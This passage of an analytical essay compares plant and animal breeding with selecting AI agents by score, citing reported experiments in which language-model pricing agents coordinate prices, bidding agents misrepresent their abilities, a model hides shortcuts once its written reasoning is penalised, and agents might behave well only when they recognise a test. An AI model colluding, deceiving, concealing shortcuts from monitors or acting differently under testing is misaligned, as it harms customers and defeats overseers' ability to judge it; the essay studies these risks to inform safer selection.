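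Real agents might do better than the simulated ones, whose strategies were fixed in advance and who could not communicate or identify one another. Users in the simulation also copied whoever earned the most individually. None of these studies of language-model agents kept or discarded whole groups based on their joint score, so the evidence for group scoring comes mainly from the much simpler agents of 2018.

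### Joint profit at the customers' expense

Scoring a group on its total works well in the apple games because everyone affected is a player, but in a market, agents can raise their joint score by taking more from customers.

Suppose two shops use AI agents to set the price of an item that costs them 6 to supply. Each of 100 customers will buy one item from whichever shop is cheaper, at any price up to 10. If competition has brought both prices down to 7, each shop sells 50 items and makes a profit of 50. If both charge 10, each makes 200. But a shop that then cuts its price to 9 takes all the customers and makes 300.

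A developer that selected agents for their own profit would favour the price cut, while one that selected pairs of agents for joint profit would favour keeping both prices at 10. Customers would then pay 1,000 in total instead of 700 for the same goods. Competing less increases the amount of grain that wheat produces, but it would not increase what these shops produce.

Language-model agents have colluded in this way in experiments. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Yingtao Tian in which one language model wrote strategic guidance for two agents in a market, and the agents used it to coordinate their prices. The study is weak evidence of how often agents collude in real markets. But a company that supplied pricing agents to several competing shops would be in a similar position to the model that wrote the guidance. If the company kept whichever version of its agents earned its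 clients the most in total, it could select for collusion without anyone asking for it.

Scoring agents individually does not protect customers either. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Zonghao Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts, reflected on the results, and then rewrote their own instructions. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

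In both cases, the score leaves out the effect on customers. Muir's hens became gentler because attacks on cage-mates reduced the number of eggs, whereas Wade's beetles could meet their target by eating one another. A score for pricing agents would therefore have to fall when customers pay more for the same goods. But shops buy the agents, and they have little reason to choose one that protects customers at the shops' expense. A developer would probably adopt such a score only if the law required all developers to do so.

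### Restraint that a model can fake

In a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, Darwin wrote that people "can act only on external and visible characters". This limit matters little when breeding for height, because the stem a breeder sees is the same stem that shades neighbouring plants. With a language model, the visible trait is often what the model writes about its own behaviour, which may not match what it does.

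*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working through a problem. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Judging the model by its written reasoning would therefore have overstated its improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

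The result concerns shortcuts, not competition between agents, but a developer selecting for restraint could make the same mistake. Penalising agents for writing that they plan to mislead a rival might produce agents that mislead rivals without writing about it.

Boudry and Friederich discuss a more deliberate kind of concealment, in which an AI system understands how people select it and pretends to be cooperative. They object that a system would already have to be selfish to want to deceive its selectors, so such deception cannot explain how selfishness arises. That objection is fair for deliberate deception, but Google's result suggests that concealment can develop without such a motive. Training that penalises mentioning a shortcut can favour silence directly, just as the charge per token favoured agents that skipped their working.

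They also argue that selfishness would have to build up over many generations of AI systems without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is reassuring only if developers can still see signs of selfishness. When they select against a sign, they can remove it without removing the selfish behaviour, which makes selfishness harder to detect in the next generation.

A developer can avoid part of the problem by scoring what agents do, just as breeders can weigh the grain without understanding the roots. But a single score can miss other harms. Boudry and Friederich note that breeders worked for centuries without understanding the molecular basis of inheritance, and that potato breeding sometimes produced poisonous varieties. Weighing the harvest would not have revealed the poison, so someone had to test for it separately.

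A potato variety may do worse on a farm than in a trial because the soil is poorer, but it cannot recognise the trial. An AI agent that can tell a test from ordinary use may show restraint only in the test. Developers would therefore also have to check how agents behave in ordinary use, including how they treat people who are not their customers.
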